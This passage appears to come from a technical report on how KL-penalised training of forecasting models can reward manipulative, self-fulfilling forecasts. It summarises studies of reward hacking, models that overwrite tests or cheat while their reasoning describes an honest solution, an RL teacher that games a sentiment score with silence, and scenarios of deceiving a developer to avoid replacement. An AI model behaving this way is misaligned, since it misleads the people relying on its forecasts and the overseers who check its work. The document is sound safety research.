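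The reinforcement learning threshold is very conservative. With ten states and rewards discounted by 10% per step, it is about 7.6 million times the sensitivity of the rewards, even if only the rewards change. In the paper's grid-world simulations, where one agent steers and others can override its moves, training converged only when the penalty was large enough, and larger penalties made it converge faster. With the penalty fixed at 1, training failed to converge when the other agents responded very sharply to small changes.

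Chen and Huang's penalty is closer to a KL penalty. They reward randomness in the policy, which at each decision is equivalent to penalizing KL divergence from a base model that chooses every action with equal probability. If this penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's response, the performatively optimal policy is unique. Similarly, in the bank's feedback model, β above a/4 guarantees a single stable solution and β above a/2 guarantees a single optimum.

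In longer tasks, a stronger penalty may not be enough. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, also prove convergence above a threshold, but only if the policy has a limited effect on how one state leads to the next. Part of their bound on convergence speed depends on that effect and not on the penalty, so increasing the penalty can't compensate for an effect that is too large. Chen and Huang's uniqueness result has a similar restriction. This restriction could matter for a model that makes a chain of forecasts, where one forecast changes the situation for the next.

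Sudden reactions to predictions can also keep retraining from settling. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such reactions as common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. It gives an example with no stable point, where retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

The newspaper could see the same pattern. Suppose depositors trust its alarming forecasts only if fewer than 10% of the previous model's forecasts were manipulative. Manipulation then gains a when they trust the newspaper and zero otherwise. With a/β = 6 and ε = 0.05, the rate of manipulation jumps to 95.5%, returns to 5% when depositors stop listening, and jumps again when they regain trust. Raising β ends the cycle only once it exceeds about 1.34·a, which keeps the rate below 10% even when depositors trust every forecast. For a = 0.15, this threshold is about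 0.2. At that value, a skill gain of 0.021 multiplies the odds of the better answer by only 1.11.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what can be guaranteed without assuming that the environment responds smoothly, which is hard to verify. He considers mixtures of policies, which pick one at random at the start of each episode. Some mixture always comes arbitrarily close to local stability, meaning that no small adjustment would noticeably raise its average reward in the environments it creates. But in one of his examples, every mixture falls short of the best fixed alternative by at least a constant amount. The difficulty comes from policies that change how states follow one another, so it does not arise for a forecaster that answers one question per episode.

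## How much depends on the base model's prior over manipulative forecasts?

Most of the bank calculations assume that the base model publishes a manipulative forecast one time in a thousand. Nobody has measured this rate for a real forecaster. An error in it matters a lot for some questions and little for others.

While manipulation stays rare after training, its probability is approximately

P(manipulative) ≈ ε·exp(Δ/β)

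so a base rate ten times lower makes manipulation ten times rarer. The even-odds coefficient β*, at which manipulation becomes as likely as honesty, depends on ε only through a logarithm. The table shows both effects for the bank's gain of 0.15.

| Base rate ε | Manipulation at β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 | At β = 0.01 | Even-odds β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 95% | over 99.99% | 0.0326 |
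| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 64% | 99.97% | 0.0217 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.18% | 77% | 0.0109 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 0.33% | 0.0072 |

At β = 0.05, cutting the base rate from one in a thousand to one in a million makes manipulation a thousand times rarer. The same cut only halves the even-odds coefficient, from 0.0217 to 0.0109.

A lower base rate also lets a developer keep more of the benefit of training. To hold manipulation at 2%, β must be about 0.05 if the base rate is one in a thousand, but only 0.015 if it is one in a million. On the earlier question where the base model gave the more skilful answer 20% of the time, training raises that answer's probability to 28% when β is 0.05 and to 50% when β is 0.015.

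### Many wordings, one base rate

The base rate covers every text that contains the manipulative forecast, so checking a single wording can badly understate it. Suppose the base model can produce 1,000 different texts that raise the alarm about the bank, each with a probability of one in a million. A developer who checked only one of these texts would calculate an even-odds coefficient of 0.0109, when the correct value is 0.0217.

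Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, faced this problem when they studied how often models give dangerous chemical or biological instructions. In most of their experiments they computed the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses every rewording. In a smaller experiment they sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a key term. This catches many rewordings but takes much more computation.

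Whether a forecast of "90%" is manipulative depends on the honest forecast and on how readers would react, so a key term is not enough to identify a manipulative forecast.

### Some contexts are much riskier than others

The base rate also varies from one question to the next. Imagine two newspapers whose base models both manipulate in 0.1% of forecasts on average. At the first, the rate is 0.1% for every question. At the second, it is 10% for one question in a hundred, perhaps those about banks already in the news, and zero for the rest. If training multiplies the odds of manipulation by 20, the results are:

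| | Overall rate after training | Rate on the riskiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| First newspaper | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Second newspaper | 0.7% | 69% |

The second newspaper manipulates less often overall because its rate can't exceed 100% on the risky questions, and on the others the prior probability of manipulation is zero, so the tilt can't raise it. But most of its forecasts about troubled banks are manipulative.

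Testing each question once would not reveal the difference. If the developer tests 100 random questions once each, each base model has about a 90% chance of producing no manipulative forecasts. If the developer samples each question 50 times, each model produces about five manipulative forecasts on average, but the first model's are scattered across questions while the second model's come from one or two.

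Real models vary this much on other behaviours. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Rewording a request without any adversarial purpose could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

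Instructions can matter as much as wording. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on models fine-tuned to exploit flaws in the tests that score their work. Two of them, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, had similar abilities but very different base rates. When the prompt asked them to look for flaws, both exploited about 35% of new types. Without that request, GPT-OSS still did so in about 25% of cases, but Qwen in less than 5%.

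Forecasting has an additional risk if the base rate of manipulative forecasts is high on the questions where readers are most responsive. Human writing about bank runs may be most alarmist when depositors are nervous, so a model that imitates it could combine a large ε with a large Δ. Averages over all questions would then understate the danger.

### Estimating a rare base rate

Jones and colleagues found a way to extrapolate from a small test to many more queries. For each query they estimate p, the probability that a response shows the behaviour, and convert it to −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to predict the highest p in a larger set. They used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, and 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

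If the bank's base rate is estimated at 0.001 but could be ten times lower or higher, the even-odds coefficient is between 0.016 and 0.033, and the probability of manipulation at β = 0.05 is between 0.2% and 17%. A developer can use such an estimate to recognize that they are close to the tipping point, but it is too rough to certify that manipulation will stay below 1%. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, but a newspaper's queries might change when a financial crisis begins.

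Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed per query. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an altered forecaster raises the alarm half the time instead of one time in a thousand. If every alarming text has the same weight, each counts as 0.002 of an alarm, and 500 samples give the base rate to within about 4%. On average, 500 samples from the original model would contain half an alarm. In practice the weights vary, but they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

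A developer who has already trained a forecaster at a low β could use it as the altered model. If manipulation scores well and training reinforced it, that forecaster will manipulate more often than the base model. The developer can compute the probability of each text under both models.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They train an altered version of the model without examples of the rare event, and limit how far it moves from the original so that the importance weights stay stable. The main danger is that the altered model learns to produce only a few wordings of the event. Most estimates are then too low, and an occasional sample with an enormous weight makes them unreliable.

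For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method's 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If a developer overestimated a base rate of one in 100 million by that factor, the calculated even-odds coefficient for the bank would rise only from 0.0081 to 0.0096. The method has so far worked on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading systems.

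Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They repeatedly shift sampling effort toward partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour, judging by the model's internal representations. This might suit forecasts whose reasoning becomes alarmist well before they give a number.

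### Behaviour that no demonstrator ever showed

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that training the base model only on the work of honest forecasters can't bring ε to zero if the model is a Bayesian imitator. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how its demonstrators behave, weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability and by how well it predicted their past actions.

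Suppose the newspaper's base model has learned from 10,000 honest forecasts, none about an online-only bank. The forecasters might always be honest, or they might be honest until the first online-only bank comes up and then publish whatever scores best. Both hypotheses fit the 10,000 forecasts equally well, so their relative weight after training is the same as in the prior. When an online-only bank does come up, the base model must therefore give some probability to the manipulative forecast.

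To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−L), so simpler hypotheses get more weight. If the clause about online-only banks adds n bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−n) times the weight of the first. The same clause could be added to any other hypothesis about the forecasters, so at least about 2^(−n) of the imitator's total weight goes to hypotheses that predict manipulation after the new event, which gives a lower limit on ε.

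Their Theorem 1 turns this into a limit on KL divergence. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x, and let ξ be the imitator. Let U be the reward to maximize, E an event that has just happened for the first time, and v any value below the highest expected reward that ξ predicts is achievable. Then some policy earns more than v while its KL divergence from ξ, over the whole remaining period, is less than about

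K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) + d bits

One bit is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used elsewhere in this report. ξ(history) is the probability the imitator assigned to everything so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches possible plans.

The proof constructs this policy with a program that searches for a plan worth more than v, using the number v·ξ(history) to check candidates. Adding "after E, follow this plan" to each hypothesis takes at most n bits, where n is the number given by the formula. The imitator therefore already assigns the plan a probability of at least 2^−n, so a policy that always follows the plan has a correspondingly small divergence from the imitator. The same calculation gave a divergence of ln(1/ε) for a model that always manipulates.

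The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, which raises K(E). But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The length of the remaining period is also absent, which matters for a forecaster that answers many questions in one episode. Earlier, we treated the base model's forecasts as independent, so manipulating n unrelated events incurred the KL penalty n times. But a language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting an alarmist style, which it then keeps for the whole episode. Manipulating 20 unrelated banks then gains 3 points in total but incurs the divergence of 6.9 only once, so the even-odds coefficient rises from 0.0217 to 0.43.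 This assumes that training sums both the scores and the KL divergence over the episode.

The same effect could make complicated manipulation worthwhile. If the extra clause took 1,000 bits, its divergence would be 693 nats, and a gain of 0.15 on one forecast would outweigh the KL penalty only at coefficients of about 0.0002 or lower. Over 1,000 forecasts with that gain, the threshold would rise to 0.22.

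No real language model performs Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They treat Solomonoff induction as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so they take the results as a warning about better imitators. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy with a small divergence exists. A training algorithm may never find that policy, and nobody knows the length of the relevant programs in a real system.

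### Close to the base model, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues point out in their Proposition 1 that even when training is perfectly cautious, the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the imitator, which may differ from the people it imitates. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the trained model can be far from those people even if it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to them.

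Suppose the newspaper's editors never publish a manipulative forecast, while one in a thousand of the base model's forecasts is manipulative. The divergence of the editors from the base model is only 0.001. A trained model identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the editors, because it sometimes produces manipulative forecasts and they never do. Learning by prediction keeps the editors' divergence from the base model small, but it doesn't limit the trained model's divergence from the editors.

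The trained model's divergence from the editors is infinite only if the editors never manipulate. If they manipulated once in a billion forecasts, it would be about 0.013, which is harmless. The difference between the base model and the editors is larger when training amplifies manipulation. A model that always manipulates has a divergence of 6.9 from the base model and 20.7 from the editors. Penalizing divergence from the editors would therefore lower the bank's even-odds coefficient from 0.0217 to 0.0072, but the developer has no exact model of the editors.

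### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with the open-weight language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while an unmodified Mixtral played the student. A sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received more reward for more positive replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

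The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but struggled to tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never started to improve. A sharp tipping point could cause this pattern, but so could ordinary problems with optimization. They replaced the penalty with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which the agent's design enforced, and trained agents with final budgets of 10 and 20. An agent with a budget of 10 can always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. With a budget of 20, the figure is once in about 485 million.

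The best strategy the agents found was to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few empty messages, after which the base model already gave further silence a high probability. Agents with a budget of 20 also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into each conversation.

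In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than that of agents with a KL budget of 20 in 88.7% of pairs, and better than that of agents with a budget of 10 in 84.7%. The researchers also made conversations longer without changing the total budget, which lowered the divergence per token. Empty messages remained about as frequent at a budget of 10 and became more frequent at 20. For this reason, the researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence of an episode.

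Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the base model gave this simple behaviour more probability than its training data justified. They did not search the data to check. Text from the web contains many formatting errors, and a model might have learned from them that blank lines follow blank lines.

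The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the result does not show that reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple. The researchers say that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the theorem's full effect. For forecasters, the closest parallel is a repetitive habit such as giving every bank a 90% chance of a run, which would add little KL divergence after the first few forecasts.

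### An imitator that asks for help

To avoid the problem, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses' predictions, but this one gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

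Suppose there are three hypotheses about the newspaper's editors, with weights of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under these hypotheses, the editors answer "90%" with probability 0, 0.001 and 0.5 respectively, and otherwise answer "60%". An ordinary imitator takes the weighted average of these probabilities, so it answers "90%" about 0.5% of the time. If the cautious imitator counts all three hypotheses as plausible, it never answers "90%", answers "60%" half the time and asks an editor the other half. If it ignores the third hypothesis, it asks only 0.1% of the time.

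The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a parameter α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough relative to the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with high probability the imitator always keeps the true hypothesis. In that case, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. A trained model's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second.

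The imitator needs less help over time, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But it can't be computed exactly in practice, and nobody has a reliable approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of models, but hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might lack an important hypothesis. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could keep a system from fully using superhuman abilities.

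If human forecasters sometimes exaggerate, the imitator may do so too. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also assumes that the environment responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. This may not hold for forecasts, because depositors might react more strongly to an AI model's forecast than to the same number from an editor. A forecast that was harmless from the editor could then cause a bank run.

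### Can training data change the base rate?

Developers can also try to influence ε through the text they train the base model on. Experiments on this have so far studied other kinds of bad behaviour, and none tested forecasts.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained several Anthropic models on synthetic documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Another set described Claude as never doing this. Neither set contained demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The effect was not consistent across model sizes.

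Training on the documents changed a rarer behaviour by a larger factor. The researchers gave models programming tasks and showed them how to overwrite the tests that graded their code. Haiku, a smaller model, tried to overwrite the tests in 0.02% of cases without the documents and in 0.09% after training on those that described frequent reward hacking. If the base rate of manipulative bank forecasts rose by the same factor, manipulation at β = 0.05 would rise from 0.4% to 1.8%, but the even-odds coefficient would rise only from 0.018 to 0.021.

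More realistic later training brought test overwriting back to roughly zero, but it may not have removed everything the models learned from the documents. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, which left little sign of reward-seeking, and then trained them on tasks that rewarded hacking. The models that had earlier been trained on documents about frequent reward hacking sought reward much more often afterwards.

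In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that a model can know about a hack without tending to use it. They trained four open-weight models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. The models learned the methods, but most did not cheat more often unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. After reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, both Olmo models cheated reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A measured base rate near zero therefore did not predict which models would learn to cheat.

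In separate runs, the researchers described the hacks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat at most of the KL coefficients tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). Passing the tests was worth 4 points. Taken at face value, dividing that by even the largest coefficient, 0.02, gives an exponent of 200, which is enough to outweigh any plausible base rate. The comparison is rough, because algorithms of this type usually rescale rewards.

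At a KL coefficient of 0.02, the Olmo 32B model more often cheated while writing reasoning that described an honest solution. The researchers suspect memorization, but the exponential tilt could also be a cause. Among manipulative answers with equal scores, the tilt favours those with the highest probability under the base model, and reasoning that openly discusses cheating may have low probability. A manipulative forecast could likewise come with ordinary reasoning.

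Text from the start of training can have larger effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one harmful but useful action, such as deceiving a developer to avoid replacement.

| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by added text | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
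|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Lowering the rate from 45% to 9% divides the odds by about eight. Dividing the odds for the bank's base rate of 0.001 by the same factor would reduce manipulation at β = 0.05 from 2.0% to 0.24%, and the even-odds coefficient from 0.0217 to 0.0166. But a result about frequent choices between two written options may not carry over to a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand forecasts.

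After further training for safety and helpfulness, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the positive text still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about bad behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, the kind of training a scored forecaster undergoes.

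They also found that adding the positive text only near the end of base training gave most of the benefit. By contrast, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the training documents and found that models trained on these reflections from the beginning followed the intended principles better than models trained on them only late. Only the early start improved choices in dilemmas about AI risk.

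Any benefit from such text has to last until outcome-scored training begins. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it will. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens describing AI dispatchers that choose ships according to an egalitarian charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured profit over the charter.

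The type of later training mattered too. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, though the training examples favoured neither motive in either case. Forecasters trained on scores could similarly lose an honest disposition instilled beforehand, and the loss might be hard to notice in conversation. The model that followed the charter 13% of the time showed knowledge of its rules and endorsed them about as readily as the one that followed it 90% of the time. Asking a forecaster whether it would exaggerate the danger to a bank is therefore a poor substitute for sampling its forecasts.

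## Do trained forecasters reach the tilted optimum?

The exponential tilt describes a model that has solved the penalized problem exactly. Real training uses a limited number of steps and samples, and some developers use no KL penalty.

In 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different proper scoring rule: the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, and two beta scores that put extra weight on errors in a chosen range of probabilities. Each copy trained for 200 steps of 32 questions, with eight answers per question and no KL penalty. The Brier-trained copy reduced the average squared error by the 0.021 mentioned earlier.

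Without a KL penalty, β is zero, and the tilt puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer. Under all five scoring rules, that answer is the event's true probability given the available information. At the optimum, the five models would therefore make identical forecasts and give the same number each time a question was repeated. Instead, their forecasts differed, and their answers varied when a question was repeated. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 4.3 points for the model trained on the logarithmic score and 9.5 points for one of the beta models. A breakdown of the errors also suggested that forecasts from two of the five models had more random scatter than the base model's. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but runs that had reached the optimum would not differ even by chance.

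Even when a paper reports a KL coefficient, the penalty may not keep the model close to its base model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with an initial coefficient of 0.005, but they reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each outer iteration. The penalty slowed drift within each iteration but didn't limit the total. If each iteration reached its optimum, 100 of them would have the same effect as one iteration with a coefficient of 0.00005. Even with a fixed reference, a coefficient of 0.005 would multiply the odds of manipulation in the bank example by about 10 trillion.

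*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a setting where influence is possible, because its models forecast events that have not yet happened. Each evening the system issues 500 questions that should resolve the next day, and three small open-weight models search the web and answer each question four times. The system stores the answers, scores them with the Brier reward once the outcomes are known, and updates the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days. The paper gives no KL coefficient, so readers cannot calculate a tilted optimum from it. The stored forecasts also had no obvious way to reach people who might act on them.

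### What replaces the coefficient

When there is no penalty, the length of training can take its place. Suppose that each step multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(η·s(y)) and renormalizes, where η is the step size. This update is a form of mirror descent. If the scores stay fixed, then after T steps the model is

π_T(y) = π₀(y)·exp(ηT·s(y)) / Z

which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/(ηT). Doubling the number of steps halves the effective coefficient. For the bank, with a base rate of one in a thousand and a gain of 0.15, manipulation reaches even odds when ηT is 6.91/0.15, or about 46.

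A plain policy gradient behaves very differently. Give each answer its own adjustable number, called a logit, and let the model's probabilities be proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The gradient of the expected score changes each logit at the rate

π(y)·( s(y) − average score )

The factor π(y) appears because the model learns about an answer only as often as it gives that answer. With one honest and one manipulative answer, let q be the current probability of manipulation. The manipulative logit then rises at the rate q(1 − q)Δ and the honest one falls at the same rate, so the log odds change at

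2q(1 − q)Δ

When q is small, this is close to zero. Integrating from a small base rate ε to even odds gives a time (step size multiplied by number of steps) of about 1/(2εΔ), compared with ln(1/ε)/Δ for mirror descent. For the bank, these are about 3,333 and 46. The table gives the exact integrals for a gain of 0.15. We derived this comparison ourselves for the simplest possible learner, and we have not measured it in a language model.

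| Base rate ε | Time to even odds, mirror descent | Time to even odds, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 31 | 361 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 | 3,376 |
| 1 in a million | 92 | 3.3 million |

Under the plain gradient, a base rate ten times lower makes the wait about ten times longer. A low base rate therefore gives far more protection during training than at the optimum, where it affects the even-odds coefficient only logarithmically.

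The training method can also change which answer a model learns first. In the earlier question, the base model gives the more skilful answer 20% of the time, and that answer gains 0.021. Under mirror descent, the bank's manipulative forecast reaches even odds after 46 units of time, and the skilful answer does so after 66. Under the plain gradient, the skilful answer reaches even odds after 155 units, when manipulation has risen only from 0.100% to 0.105%. After 658 units, the skilful answer is at 94% and manipulation is at 0.12%. In the exact tilt, a coefficient low enough to bring the skilful answer to 94% makes manipulation almost certain.

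No single value of β describes this half-trained model. After 155 units, the skilful answer is as common as in a tilt with β = 0.015, while manipulation is as rare as in a tilt with β = 3.1. A developer who estimated an effective β from ordinary forecasting improvements would greatly overestimate the risk of a rare manipulative answer in this model.

The protection disappears where manipulation is already fairly common. If the base model gives an alarming forecast one time in ten for banks in the news, the plain gradient brings that forecast to even odds in 44 units, well before the skilful answer reaches even odds. A language model also shares its parameters across questions, so training on those banks could make alarming forecasts more likely on questions where the base model gave them much less often.

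The wait before the transition also depends on whether different wordings of a forecast share parameters. Suppose the honest and the manipulative forecast each come in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and every wording has a separate logit. Each logit then moves a thousand times more slowly, and the wait grows from about 3,400 units to 3.4 million. Mirror descent takes 46 units regardless of the number of wordings. A real model falls somewhere between these cases, because reinforcing one alarming text usually makes similar texts more likely. Both the 2025 forecaster and the FutureWorld models also used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so neither formula gives a reliable estimate of when the transition happens.

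### What convergence theorems guarantee

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the plain gradient does eventually find the best answer. They assume that each answer has its own logit and that the learner knows the exact gradient. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall from the best possible score after t steps is at most

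5 / (t·c²)

where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has had so far. They also prove that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, apart from constant factors.

For a base rate of one in a thousand, c² is one in a million. The theorem then guarantees that the bank forecaster is within 0.015 of the best score after about 333 million steps. Our equation for the two-answer case gives about 8,600 steps. The theorem also covers less favourable cases, including ones where the probability of the best answer falls before it rises.

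Mei and colleagues illustrate such a case with three answers that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They compare two starting models that both give the worst answer 94% of the time. One gives the best answer 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it converges quickly. The other has these two probabilities swapped and takes a quite different path, because the gradient initially raises the logit of the second-best answer more than four times as fast as that of the best one. A forecaster could similarly learn a common honest improvement long before a rare manipulative forecast that scores slightly better.

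Mei and colleagues also study training that rewards randomness, measured by the entropy of the model's answers. With exact gradients, such training approaches its optimum exponentially fast. This result also applies to KL penalties, because penalizing divergence from the base model is the same as rewarding entropy and adding β·ln π₀(y) to the score of each answer. If the number of answers is finite and each has nonzero probability under the base model, the new scores are bounded and the optimum is the exponential tilt.

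The exponential rate does not help the model leave a very small base rate. With the penalty, the log odds in the two-answer case change at

2q(1 − q)·( Δ − β × the change in log odds so far )

At the start, manipulation grows at the same rate as it would without a penalty. For the bank at β = 0.02, the tilted optimum has a 64% probability of manipulation. The model takes about 4,050 units to get halfway there, to 32%, which is about a fifth longer than the roughly 3,370 units it takes without a penalty. Convergence becomes fast only once manipulation is already common.

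### Rare forecasts and noisy scores

The theorems assume an exact gradient, which contains some information about every answer, however rare, but a training run learns only from the answers it samples. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 experiment sampled 51,200 answers per model (200 × 32 × 8). If a behaviour has a base rate of one in a million on every question, a run of this size has a 95% chance of never producing it. The behaviour's probability can then change only as a side effect of other learning.

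If every question allowed influence, a base rate of one manipulative answer in a thousand would give about 51 examples. If only one question in a hundred did, the model would answer such questions 512 times, with a 60% chance that none of those answers was manipulative. The FutureWorld runs were smaller. Han and colleagues discarded questions whose outcomes were unavailable at the scheduled time, about 36% in a five-day check, so eight days of training would have produced roughly 10,300 scored answers per model.

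Sampling one manipulative forecast is not enough either, because the bank's 90% forecast is wrong one time in ten and then scores very badly. A developer would need to see about ten such forecasts, each published for a different bank, before their average advantage of 0.15 was twice its standard error. At a base rate of one in a thousand, that takes about 10,000 published forecasts.

For a small shift like the one in the concert forecasts, the base model often produces shifted numbers, but the best shift gains only about 0.0027. Comparing forecasts of 70% and 76.7% with the same level of confidence would take about 52,000 concerts for each number. The average gradient still points toward exaggeration, but in a run as short as the published ones, chance could easily move the forecasts further than this incentive does.

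Developers also change their rewards to make rare answers easier to learn. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state their confidence in it. They found that a Brier-type reward alone reduced exploration on hard questions, so they added a reward for being correct. One likely reason is that a model with very low confidence earns almost the same Brier-type reward whether it is right or wrong. At 5% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.0975 and an incorrect one −0.0025. Adding a full point for a correct answer increases the difference from 0.1 to 1.1.

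Their questions concerned past events, but the same reward would be a poor choice for the bank. Their Brier-type score adds one to the ordinary Brier reward when the named answer is correct. This rule raised the bank's manipulation gain from 0.15 to 0.45. Adding accuracy with equal weight would raise it to 0.75, because the forecast of a run is now correct 90% of the time instead of 60%. A reward that encourages models to explore can therefore increase what they gain from influence.

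### Comparing answers on a shared outcome

Most of these forecasters learn by comparing several answers to the same question. If the forecasts can affect the event, this comparison can hide the advantage of manipulation.

Suppose the newspaper's model gives four answers about the bank, three of "60%" and one of "90%". The newspaper publishes one at random and later scores all four against what happened. If it publishes "90%", the chance of a run is 90%, and the "90%" answer scores 0.09 more than the others on average. If it publishes "60%", the chance is 60%, and the "90%" answer scores 0.09 less. The newspaper is three times as likely to publish "60%", so across both cases the "90%" answer scores 0.045 less on average. Training therefore makes that answer less likely, even though a model that always answered "90%" would score 0.15 higher than one that always answered "60%".

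The result reverses if three of the four answers are "90%", and the honest one then loses by 0.045. Training of this kind strengthens whichever forecast the model already gives most often, so a base model that is mostly honest about the bank would stay honest and a mostly alarmist one would become more alarmist. The exponential tilt, by contrast, moves both toward "90%".

The incentive to manipulate returns in full if a developer takes one forecast per bank, publishes it and compares its score with a baseline that the forecast cannot affect, such as the average score on similar banks. Scoring several forecasts against the same outcome removes much of the luck from the comparison, which is one reason developers like it. When forecasts affect outcomes, it also removes most of the information about how a different published forecast would have changed the outcome.

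### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these models, normally subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division changes the effective size of Δ, so a trivial gain from influence can get as much reinforcement as a large one. Suppose training uses expected scores, and in a group of eight answers, seven have the same score and one has a higher score. If the advantage is 0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.05 and the better answer's rescaled reward is about 2.65. If the advantage is only 0.0015, the standard deviation is a hundred times smaller and the rescaled reward is still about 2.65.

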